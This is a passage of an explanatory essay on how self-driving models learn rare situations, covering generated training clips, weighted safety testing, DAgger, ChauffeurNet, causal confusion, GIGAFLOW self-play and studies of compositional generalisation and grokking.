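This is a very large improvement for 500 clips, but the 99 examples could show only a few different trucks, since a ten-second clip at ten frames a second contains a hundred images. If any of the clips used to adapt the generator were also in the test, the result would be too favourable. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the generator's variety and how much from showing the detector the truck more often, which engineers could have done by repeating the real clips. The result covers only finding the truck, which is easier than deciding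 how to drive behind it.

### Real and generated clips in a driving test

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, tested driving in closed loop. They wanted to use dashcam footage because it records many odd events, but it usually shows only the view ahead, and their driving model also needs side views. Their software works out how the camera moved, estimates the distance to each surface, and calculates where those surfaces would appear from the side cameras. A video generator fills in the rest, adding synthetic surroundings to the real event in front of the car.

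The team gave NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 model extra training on different mixtures of clips and let it drive through rare scenes in NVIDIA's simulator. The scenes involved complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks. In the table, a higher score means better driving.

| Extra training | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
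| Random clips and NVIDIA's rare clips, with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and NVIDIA's rare clips, with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| As above, plus Waymo's rare clips, with real side views | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| As above, plus Waymo's rare clips, with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

About four fifths of the best model's improvement on both measures came from the random clips, which may have helped mostly by adapting the model to the cameras and the simulator. Liu and colleagues say that training with their generated views raised the score from 0.534 to 0.748. However, this training also included the random clips, which alone had raised the score to 0.716.

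Liu and colleagues describe 53 events with two runs each, but the published averages match only 18 scenes: eight intersections, two with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two with roadworks. If there were only 18, the rare clips reduced the number of scenes with a collision from two to none. Even if the clips made no difference, two collisions would both happen with the same model half the time by chance. The experiment is better evidence that generated side views can nearly match real ones, which would make ordinary dashcam footage useful for training.

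With generated views, adding Waymo's clips raised scores for uncommon vehicles, cyclists and roadworks, but lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the data. NVIDIA's rare clips included 62 in which a police officer or road worker directed traffic, while Waymo's included none. NVIDIA's also included 671 with cones or closures that override the lane markings, compared with 52 in Waymo's. Adding rare clips that don't show the scenes the model needs lowers those scenes' share of the data. However, the decline could be chance, since there were apparently only eight intersections in total.

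### Waymo's World Model

The front view in *OpenLongTail* always comes from a real recording, so somebody must have filmed the event. Waymo (2026) wants to simulate events that its fleet has never encountered. Its Waymo World Model, announced on 6 February (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026), builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, most of them presumably unrelated to driving. Waymo then trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are the distances its cars measure with lasers.

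Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change what the Waymo car does, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's sample videos include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a truck facing the wrong way across the road. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because the scene starts from real footage.

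General video gives the generator knowledge that driving logs lack, such as what an elephant looks like, because elephants can be filmed away from roads. But a generated elephant may look realistic without behaving realistically. If it always walks calmly out of the way, a driving model trained on it could learn to keep going. Zeng and Dong (2026) warn in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better-looking simulations don't necessarily lead to safer driving in closed loop, and that world models can drift or invent things over long runs. Waymo says that a more efficient version of its model can simulate longer scenes while staying realistic, but its announcement reports no measured improvement in driving from any of these simulations.

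### Skipping the uneventful parts of a safety test

Safety testers have the same problem as engineers who train a model, because they can simulate millions of miles in which nothing dangerous happens. Liu and Feng use the term "curse of rarity" to mean that safety-critical events are rare in spaces with many variables. A car cutting in can differ in its speed, gap, angle and timing, and the road can be wet, curved or crowded. Ten such variables with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, few of them dangerous. Like a real road, a simulator that imitates normal traffic will rarely produce a dangerous one.

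In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues sped up safety tests by removing uneventful states. To see how this kind of shortcut helps, suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles, and the car under test crashes in one of every hundred cut-ins. That is one crash per million miles, so testers would have to simulate about 100 million miles to see 100 crashes. If they simulate only the cut-ins, they need 10,000 of them. At a tenth of a mile each, that comes to 1,000 miles, a hundred-thousandth of the distance.

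The testers then have to undo the exaggeration. Let $p(s)$ be how often a situation occurs on real roads, $q(s)$ how often it occurs in the test, and $c(s)$ the car's chance of crashing in it. The true crash rate is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,c(s) = \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,c(s),$$

so each crash in the test counts with a weight of $p(s)/q(s)$. In the cut-in example, a crash rate of 1 per cent in the test becomes one per million miles on the road.

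The calculation only works if the test includes every situation in which the car might crash. If fallen riders cause as many crashes as cut-ins, but the test omits them, the estimate will be half the true rate. Simulating more cut-ins will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

### Scenes that nobody can name or generate

Training has the same gap, because engineers can raise a scene's share of the training data only if they can find the scene or describe it to a generator. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as one that Meteor's vision-language model can name, and they call the long tail huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. That may be too optimistic, since a driving model could fail repeatedly because of a combination of glare, road texture and camera angle that has no ready description. Meteor also starts from failures in existing training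 clips, so it has no starting point for a danger that no car has recorded.

A generator may also produce something more ordinary than what engineers asked for. A vision-language model classified 59 per cent of the objects in the *M4World* videos as matching the text descriptions used to request them, compared with 75 per cent in real video.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VILTA*, trained a driving model in simulation while a vision-language model edited the path of a nearby car to make it more dangerous, rather than generating a whole new scene. In difficult traffic on three maps, two of them absent from training, the driving model crashed in 34 per cent of runs on average, compared with 48 per cent for an earlier method. In normal traffic the figures were 21 and 25 per cent. But fixed rules chose each hazard from a short list that included sudden braking, cutting in and U-turns, so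 the vision-language model could make a cut-in more dangerous but couldn't add a different kind of hazard, such as a fallen rider.

Mobileye can reasonably reply that the name Meteor gives a failure can describe its cause as well as the scene. If the driving model relies on seeing legs to recognise a person, clips of pedestrians behind barriers might also help fix failures that nobody had searched for, such as missing someone kneeling beside a van or lying under a motorcycle.

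Koopman's example of a car with 100,000 kinds of surprise shows how much this could matter. Fixing one by one the tenth of them that turn up in ten billion miles leaves only about 1.1 million miles between surprises. Now suppose the kinds fall into families of 20 that share a cause, and that meeting any member lets engineers fix the whole family. The chance that the fleet has met no member of a given family is

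$$e^{-20 \times 0.1} = e^{-2} \approx 0.14.$$

The car would then go about 7.4 million miles between surprises. With families of 50, it would go almost 150 million.

Nobody has measured how large such families are. *M4World* tested its detector only on the kind of truck in the generated clips. A truck loaded with hay bales or scaffolding, which those clips didn't show, would have been a better test of whether the detector had learned about hidden vehicles in general.

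## Learning to recover from mistakes in simulation

Engineers can search old recordings for trucks full of trees, but few recordings show a car that has drifted half a metre toward the kerb and is steering back, because good drivers seldom drift that far. A model that learns only by copying good drivers can therefore end up in an unfamiliar situation through its own mistake, even on an empty road in daylight. Naumann and colleagues said such mistakes were part of the reason NVIDIA's simulated car kept leaving the road.

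Different models make different mistakes, so a fleet of human drivers can't collect in advance the situations those mistakes lead to. Engineers have to let the model drive, usually in simulation, or work out where its errors would take it.

### How one mistake leads to more

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly the harm can grow. Suppose a trip consists of $T$ decisions, and in the situations that human drivers get into, the model decides wrongly with probability $\epsilon$. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets everything wrong until the trip ends. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ wrong steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $\epsilon$, so the expected number of wrong steps is at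 most

$$\epsilon\,[\,T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\,] = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

Ross and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, $\epsilon T^2$, and cite a problem in which mistakes do grow with the square of the length.

A model that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong has about a 6 per cent chance of making a mistake on a ten-minute trip. When it does, five minutes remain on average, so if the model can't recover, its expected time in trouble is 18 seconds per trip. On a twenty-minute trip, the chance of a mistake and the time remaining both roughly double, so the expected time in trouble rises to about 70 seconds.

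This pattern holds only while a mistake is unlikely, because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the number of steps in the trip. It is also a worst case, since human drivers sometimes drift by ten centimetres and correct it, and a model can learn that from them. But the calculation shows why a very low error on recordings doesn't reliably predict how well a model will handle a long drive.

If the same model could get back on course within two seconds of each mistake, its total time off course would grow in proportion to the trip's length, from only about an eighth of a second on the ten-minute trip to a quarter of a second on the twenty-minute one.

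### DAgger: collecting corrections

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), aims for this slower growth. Engineers first train a model on an expert's driving. The model then drives while the expert records what they would have done at each moment. The engineers add these corrections to the earlier data, retrain the model on everything, and repeat. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the model's own errors lead to.

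The guarantee for the best model from these rounds is

$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}.$$

$J$ is the total cost of a trip, and $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that a single model can achieve across all the situations visited in $N$ rounds. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can undo the damage in a few seconds, $u$ is small and the cost grows linearly with $T$. But if the wrong action puts the car in front of a train, even an expert can't help. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation.

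Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games. In one, a simple controller learned from a human player to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Recording more laps by the human didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, using about a thousand examples per round, the same controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its imitator often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of standing right next to one. More of the expert's games didn't help, but DAgger supplied the missing examples.

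These experiments are small and use very simple models, but they separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its content unusually well. About 15,000 examples that included the learner's own errors were enough on a track where additional expert laps had not helped.

DAgger is hard to use on real roads because a half-trained car would have to make mistakes in traffic, and the expert would have to judge how far to turn the wheel without feeling the car respond. Supervised cars can record similar corrections when a driver takes over from the software, but careful drivers take over before a mistake gets much worse.

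### ChauffeurNet and artificial mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a way to avoid both problems. The Waymo researchers trained a model on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, split into 26 to 30 million examples. Perception software turned each moment into a simple overhead map of the roads and traffic lights, with other road users drawn as boxes. The model planned the car's path for the next two seconds.

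Although the model didn't have to interpret camera images, pure imitation wasn't enough. When a vehicle was parked on a narrow street, the car would get stuck behind it or hit it, even where passing was possible.

The team therefore altered some of the recordings. They moved the car up to half a metre from its real position, turned it by as much as 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the expert had ended up. This works with a map of boxes because software can redraw the map from the car's new position. Doing the same with camera images is much harder. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the team kept these and added penalties for any overlap between the planned path and an obstacle or the roadside. Without altered recordings, those penalties would have had little effect, because the experts never crashed.

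The planned path still had to match the altered recording, including any crash in it. To reduce the influence of imitation, the team tried halving its weight. They also tried switching it off for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and related objectives. The table shows how each version did in 20 simulated runs past a parked car and 20 that started with the car out of position on a curve.

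| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half the time | never |
| With altered recordings | about half the time | about half the time |
| With altered recordings and penalties | about half the time | about half the time |
| As above, with half the weight on imitation | about half the time | always |
| As above, with imitation off in half the examples | 10% | always |

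The altered recordings taught the model to return to its lane, but they didn't help it handle the parked car until the penalties could sometimes override the human example. The last version wasn't the best at approaching a much slower car, because it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. The tests were also small, with the parked car in only four places.

Bansal and colleagues then put the last version into a real car in place of the usual planning software. It handled turns and stop signs and drove for long periods without straying from its path. They show videos of the drives but give no failure rate. They say the model was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners and was sometimes too aggressive in new and rare situations. They expected that fixing this would require thorough practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

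### When more information makes driving worse

The team also had to keep the model from relying too heavily on the car's own path over the previous eight seconds, which was part of its input. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop at a stop sign has usually begun to slow down, so a model can predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. When that model drives, there is no human driver to begin slowing down, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples so that the model had to use other clues. In 20 later test scenes, with and without the stop sign, it responded correctly every time.

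De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied this fault more generally in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. The standard illustration is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images from a camera inside the car, which show both the road and the light, can learn to brake whenever the light is on. If engineers cover the light, the model has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car.

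The faulty model can do extremely well on recordings. Suppose drivers brake once a minute for three seconds, and the camera takes ten images a second. The light correctly predicts 29 of the 30 braking images and all 570 of the others. The model is wrong only in the image where braking begins, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent, but on the road it would never start to brake. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same combination of low open-loop error and poor closed-loop driving.

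More recordings of the same kind won't correct this, because the light comes on in all of them. The model has learned a real pattern, but it treats an effect of braking as the cause. Causal confusion is therefore more a problem of structure than of how much data the model has. This is also why engineers sometimes withhold data that looks useful, as NVIDIA's researchers did with the car's past path.

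As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train models that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then find the right subset through targeted interventions, such as letting the candidates act and comparing the results. Twenty inputs already have more than a million subsets, and the team had tested the remedy only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids the search by targeting one common source of error, the learner's own previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look, on the assumption that drivers look at what matters. Both of these methods depend on people to supply some knowledge about causes that the recorded actions don't contain.

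### Adding rewards to imitation

Reinforcement learning directly penalizes a model for relying on the dashboard light. A model that brakes only after the light comes on will crash in simulation and lose points, however well it predicts the recordings.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning based on simple rewards, using more than 100,000 miles of city driving. A common way to combine the two is to maximise a single sum:

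$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)].$$

Here $\pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the human driver's action in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of imitation. Routine traffic provides plenty of human examples, and imitating them keeps the car driving as others expect. Hardly any examples cover the moments just before a collision, but the reward still trains the model to avoid the crash.

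Lu and colleagues sorted their test scenes by the likelihood of a collision. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, the combined method reduced failures by over 38 per cent without any new recordings, though up to three fifths of the failures remained.

### GIGAFLOW: practice without human drivers

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, went further and used no human driving data. At Apple, they built a simulator called GIGAFLOW in which up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share a small town, all controlled by the same neural network. This is self-play, in which a learner improves by practising with copies of itself, as programs have done in chess and Go.

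Each simulated road user has to reach a series of destinations. It gains reward for reaching them and for staying centred in its lane, and loses reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The weights of these terms vary at random between road users, and no road user has access to the others' weights. This random weighting produces most of the variety in the traffic.

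*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a later imitation of GIGAFLOW in which a driver earns 0.25 for each point reached on its route and loses $C(1+0.1v)$ in a collision at $v$ metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a driver with $C=1$ loses 2, as much as it earns from eight points on the route. A driver with $C=0.05$ loses only 0.1, so it may force its way through if that gets it to the next point, and other drivers must learn to cope with it. In GIGAFLOW, some drivers run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Human recordings rarely show such behaviour, and nobody had to script it.

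A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It costs under $8,000, based on the team's figure of less than five dollars per million kilometres. Tesla's customers have driven ten times as far, but supervisors prevented most of the crashes that a system could have learned from.

Even in this simulator, most moments become uneventful as the driving improves. The team therefore compares the result of each action with the model's prediction and discards examples where the two are close, which can be up to 80 per cent of the total. This can increase the share of informative examples at most fivefold, for example from one in 1,000 to one in 200.

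Some skills took a very long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After a billion simulator steps, only cars on the right got through. After ten billion, cars from the left lane sometimes did, and after 100 billion, or about 90 million kilometres, every car did. Self-play makes experience easy to generate, but it doesn't reduce the amount needed, since a person learns to merge in far less time.

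### GIGAFLOW on outside tests

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the trained model on three public benchmarks without further training. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres through synthetic towns. nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes of 8 to 14 seconds based on recorded traffic. On all three, GIGAFLOW beat earlier systems trained or designed for that benchmark.

In nuPlan, the model had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The team blames nine on faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four on pedestrians who walked into the car, and two on other drivers who ran red lights. In Waymax, the model had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team considers only five both avoidable and the model's fault. The team was judging its own system, although it published videos of every case.

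The benchmarks may also be too crude to measure further progress. According to Sisask and colleagues' table, replaying the human drivers' recorded paths in Waymax gives a collision rate of 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.43 per cent for GIGAFLOW. The replays produce collisions that the real drivers didn't have because the simulated traffic no longer moves as it did in the recording.

The model drove well on real road layouts among real people's recorded positions, which is still impressive because it had trained on neither. CARLA is a weaker test of unfamiliar roads because GIGAFLOW's eight training maps were stretched and flipped versions of CARLA-style towns.

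### Three million kilometres between incidents

In the team's own simulator, the trained model drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, and one study of San Francisco found a crash every 24,800 kilometres.

The comparison makes the model look better than it is. For this test, the team set every driver to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements, and let the model make decisions more often. All the traffic consisted of copies of the same careful driver.

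In Sisask and colleagues' data, 49 per cent of collisions during training involved at least one driver with a collision weight below 0.1. Only about 19 per cent of random pairs include such a driver, so these pairs crashed roughly four times as often as the others. How cautious the other driver was made little difference. This suggests that a careful model on a real street, where it will meet careless people, can avoid only some of the crashes they cause.

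The average speed in the test was also only about 20 kilometres an hour, judging by the 17.5 years the team gives for the distance. The result shows that the simulator's drivers can drive around a town for years without crashing, which is useful for testing other systems, but it doesn't give a crash rate for a real car.

### Traffic rules that copies don't need

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, want to put a self-play model in a real car. They trained two versions on a detailed map of the city and tested them in simulation. On CARLA's test routes, the two versions scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because their models were about a tenth of the size, trained on at most 630 years of driving instead of 9,500, and hadn't practised on CARLA's maps.

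The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane, and one version had learned to avoid the red-light penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This explained about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the team examined. Most of the rest came from a difference in how CARLA defines a violation.

The team also set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent. When the team hid the lines, the outcome changed in only one case. When pedestrians were waiting at a crossing, the model stopped 39 per cent of the time.

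PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, writes that cooperative behaviour emerges from self-play "on its own". The Tartu cars cooperated, but by their own conventions. Two copies of the same driving model can settle who goes first by any signal they both respond to, just as a country can choose to drive on either side of the road. A human on the main road expects the other car to wait, so a car that has learned a different convention is dangerous however many kilometres it has practised. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

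A little human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained models on different numbers of maps, with and without human examples, and measured how often they caused collisions in simulation. With 100 maps and no human data, the rate was 28.9 per cent. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced it to 16.8 per cent, but adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 per cent.

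More varied roads had a larger effect. Without human data, the collision rate fell from 42.8 per cent with ten maps to 5.8 per cent with a thousand, and was 3.8 per cent with 50,000. Even unlimited practice on the same few roads evidently does not make up for a lack of variety, though adding variety also brings diminishing returns.

### From simulated boxes to real cameras

GIGAFLOW's model receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, not camera images. The simulator adds some noise and hides some objects, but otherwise assumes that another system has already detected the road users. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say nobody can claim self-play works in the physical world until someone has transferred such a model there. Generated camera footage could close part of the gap between simulation and real driving, but producing it for a billion miles of practice would require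 far more computing.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, use much simpler images, with plain blocks for cars and pedestrians and flat strips for lanes. Learning from images by trial and error would still be too slow, so they return to DAgger. A small "teacher" model first learns through self-play from exact positions. A larger "student" model then drives every vehicle using only the images, and at each moment the teacher shows it the path it should have taken. The teacher is software, so it can correct millions of mistakes without tiring or putting anyone at risk. Finally, they retrain only the part of the student that processes images, using pairs of real and simplified views.

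In a photorealistic simulator, the student had an average driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a model of the same design trained on human driving. The gain came mainly from scenes of medium difficulty, where the student scored 51.9 and the other model 34.6. In the most extreme scenes, which matter most for unforeseen dangers, the student did worse, scoring 21.6 compared with the other model's 32.5.

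Real cars also respond differently from simulated ones. Sisask and colleagues' models made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team randomly varied, by up to 10 per cent, how strongly each training car responded to steering and acceleration. The team hasn't yet tried its model in a real car because the model still crashes and leaves the road too often.

### Hazards outside the simulator

Reducing the world to boxes can help in unforeseen situations, because a mattress, a fallen tree and a rider lying in the road all become stationary objects, which GIGAFLOW's model has practised avoiding for millions of kilometres. The share of unseen kinds of event that the model can handle, $g$, could be high for such dangers, as long as the perception system reports them as obstacles.

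But practice in avoiding obstacles doesn't help if the perception system misses the rider. The boxes also don't show what an object is, and a plastic bag and a child of the same size call for different responses. A box doesn't change when a road worker turns the sign in their hand. The simulator contains no burning vehicles, floods or police officers waving traffic through a red light. Self-play can produce unusual behavior by road users, such as driving the wrong way, but it can't add kinds of objects or rules that the simulator's designers left out.

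## How much data a network needs to find the structure of a problem

Simulators leave out objects and rules that their designers didn't think of, so a driving model will sometimes have to work out an unfamiliar scene from familiar ones. The number of examples it needs depends on how the parts of the problem combine. This is hard to study in real traffic because nobody can write down the correct action for every possible scene, so researchers have mostly used small artificial problems, where they set the rules and can check every answer.

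### Ten features with five values each

Suppose a traffic scene has ten independent features, such as the weather, the type of road and the nearest object, and each feature has five possible values. The number of different scenes is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

Suppose also that a car must brake whenever at least one value is dangerous. A learner built on that assumption only has to find out which of the fifty values are dangerous. One harmless scene shows that the ten values in it are safe. Engineers can then test the other forty values with forty more scenes, each changing one feature of the harmless scene, so 41 well-chosen scenes are enough to determine whether the car must brake in any of the 9.8 million.

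Without the assumption, the learner can't infer anything about one scene from another. After a million different scenes, it has the right answer for about a tenth of the combinations and has to guess the rest. If scenes turn up at random, it needs about 22 million to see nine tenths of the combinations.

A network that starts with no preference among possible rules will do no better than chance on scenes it hasn't seen. For every rule that fits the recorded scenes and calls for braking in a particular unseen scene, another rule fits the same recordings and calls for driving on. More generally, no learner beats guessing on unseen cases when its performance is averaged over all possible rules, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A learner that generalises must therefore favour some rules before it sees any data. Many image networks, for example, apply the same small filter at every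 position, which amounts to assuming that a pedestrian looks the same on the left of the image as on the right.

A learner can also assume the wrong structure. In Koopman's stop sign example, the right action depends on the combination of the sign and who is holding it. A learner that treats the two separately will get some of these scenes wrong, however many it sees. It would need to consider pairs of values. Ten features with five values each have 1,125 such pairs, far more than the fifty single values but far fewer than the 9.8 million full combinations.

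### A bound on the number of examples

A standard result turns this into a number of examples. Suppose a learner considers $|H|$ possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all $m$ of its randomly drawn examples. A rule that is wrong in more than a share $\epsilon$ of scenes fits a single example with probability less than $1-\epsilon$, and all of them with probability less than $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such bad rules, so the chance that even one of them fits everything is at most $|H|\,e^{-\epsilon m}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the learner needs

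$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If each of the fifty values is either dangerous or safe, there are $2^{50}$ possible rules, about a thousand trillion. For an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, the bound is

$$m \ge 100\,(34.7 + 4.6) \approx 3{,}900.$$

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples. The table shows the same calculation for weaker assumptions and for a stricter error limit, all at 99 per cent confidence.

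| What the learner assumes | Facts to learn | Examples for 1% error | Examples for one error in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value acts alone | 50 | 3,900 | 39 million |
| Values act alone or in pairs | 1,125 | 78,000 | 780 million |
| Nothing | 9.8 million | 677 million | 6.8 trillion |

These worst-case guarantees can be very loose. If all combinations are equally likely, 45 million random scenes would already cover about 99 per cent of them, without any other assumption.

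The last column matters most for driving. Structure means the learner doesn't need examples of every combination of values, but it still needs examples of each value, including the rare ones. If one of the fifty values is "rider lying in the road" and it appears once in a million scenes, the learner will need a million scenes on average to see it once. A model with a 1 per cent error rate could still get every fallen rider wrong, because they appear in so few scenes. The guarantee also covers only scenes drawn from the same mix as the examples.

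### New commands from known words

In practice, nobody gives a neural network a list of the features that act separately. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether networks discover such regularities from examples. Its data set, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means two jumps, and "walk left" means a left turn followed by a step. Anyone who knows what "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice".

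When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, the best network trained on 80 per cent of them and got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Another network scored about 93 per cent after training on only 4 per cent of the commands, or roughly 840.

They then held back every command that combined "jump" with another word. The training data still contained "jump" on its own and all the combinations for "walk", "run" and "look". The best of 180 network designs got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. Inside one of these networks, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but the representation of "jump" was not close to any other. The network had evidently not learned to treat "jump" as the same kind of word as "walk".

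"Jump" made up about a tenth of the 100,000 training steps, so the network trained on it some 10,000 times, and too little training on the word was not the problem. When Lake and Baroni kept that share the same but included a few combinations containing "jump", accuracy on the remaining combinations rose steeply.

| Different "jump" combinations in training | Accuracy on new "jump" combinations |
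|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

An engineer with one clip of a fallen rider is in the situation shown in the first row, and repeating the clip 10,000 times may help as little as it did there. Thirty clips of fallen riders in different places could help much more.

The networks also did poorly on longer sequences. They trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and then had to carry out commands that needed 24 to 48, all built from familiar parts. The best network carried out 20.8 per cent of the longer commands correctly.

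Other researchers disputed what the test measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. One reason to take such doubts seriously is that the data contain little evidence that "jump" belongs with "walk", except that both can stand alone, while a person already knows this from elsewhere. In a follow-up described in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake, Baroni and a colleague instead tested networks on new arrangements of words they had already seen in combinations, such as "jump around right". The networks still didn't learn the general rule. Convolutional networks, which have a different design, later did better, but their errors were not systematic.

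### Practice on many small tasks

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni largely fixed the failure by changing the training, without adding hand-written rules (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). Their network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, a newer type than the networks in the first SCAN tests. In the main experiment, it trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, instead of one fixed language. For each task, it received a few worked examples and had to interpret new instructions in that grammar. Because a word's meaning could change between tasks, the network could only do well by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them.

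Twenty-five people also did one such task. After 14 examples in an invented language, they interpreted 80.7 per cent of the new instructions correctly. The network averaged 82.4 per cent and made some of the same kinds of mistake.

The SCAN experiments used a simpler version of the method and created new tasks by swapping the meanings of words of the same type. With ordinary training, a transformer still got 99.27 per cent of the new "jump" commands wrong, so the newer type of network was not enough. The method reduced the error rate to 0.22 per cent on these commands, and from 51.13 to 0.04 per cent on commands with "around right".

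This shows that a standard network can learn to recombine familiar parts almost perfectly. But swapping words within a type gives the network a strong hint that one verb can stand in for another, which the people who set up the training already knew. In driving, someone would have to decide which things are interchangeable, and a fallen rider and a fallen branch are interchangeable only for some purposes.

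The repair also worked only for the kind of novelty that the network had practised. The network failed every time on SCAN's longer sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the individual test items are new. Practising thousands of new combinations would therefore prepare a driving model for further combinations, but perhaps not for a stop sign where jet fighters cross.

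Both sets of experiments used networks that are very small by current standards. The 2023 paper reports preliminary tests suggesting that recombining parts was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Newer models have done far better at finding unfamiliar rules, at least in puzzles.

### When a network finds the rule late

A network can fit all its training data and still be far from finding the rule behind it. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Grokking* with tables of simple arithmetic. The numbers wrapped around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two, but with 97 positions instead of 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. It trained on some entries of the table and had to fill in the others.

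In one experiment, a network trained on half of a division table, about 4,700 equations. It fitted these almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but got hardly any of the other equations right until about 100,000 steps. After nearly a million steps, it got almost all of them right. The researchers called this late jump in accuracy "grokking".

The networks took longer to find the rule when they had less training data. In a related task, where the symbols stood for ways of rearranging five objects, the networks usually still found the rule with 25 to 30 per cent of the table. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median training time by 40 to 50 per cent. Training on 25 per cent of the table would therefore take roughly five to eight times as long as training on 30 per cent.

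The network in the division experiment needed more training on the data it had, but engineers who stopped after 10,000 steps would have concluded that it needed more data. Weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters toward zero and so favours simpler solutions, had an even larger effect. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other adjustments the team tried. In the sample bound, it works somewhat like reducing the number of rules to choose from.

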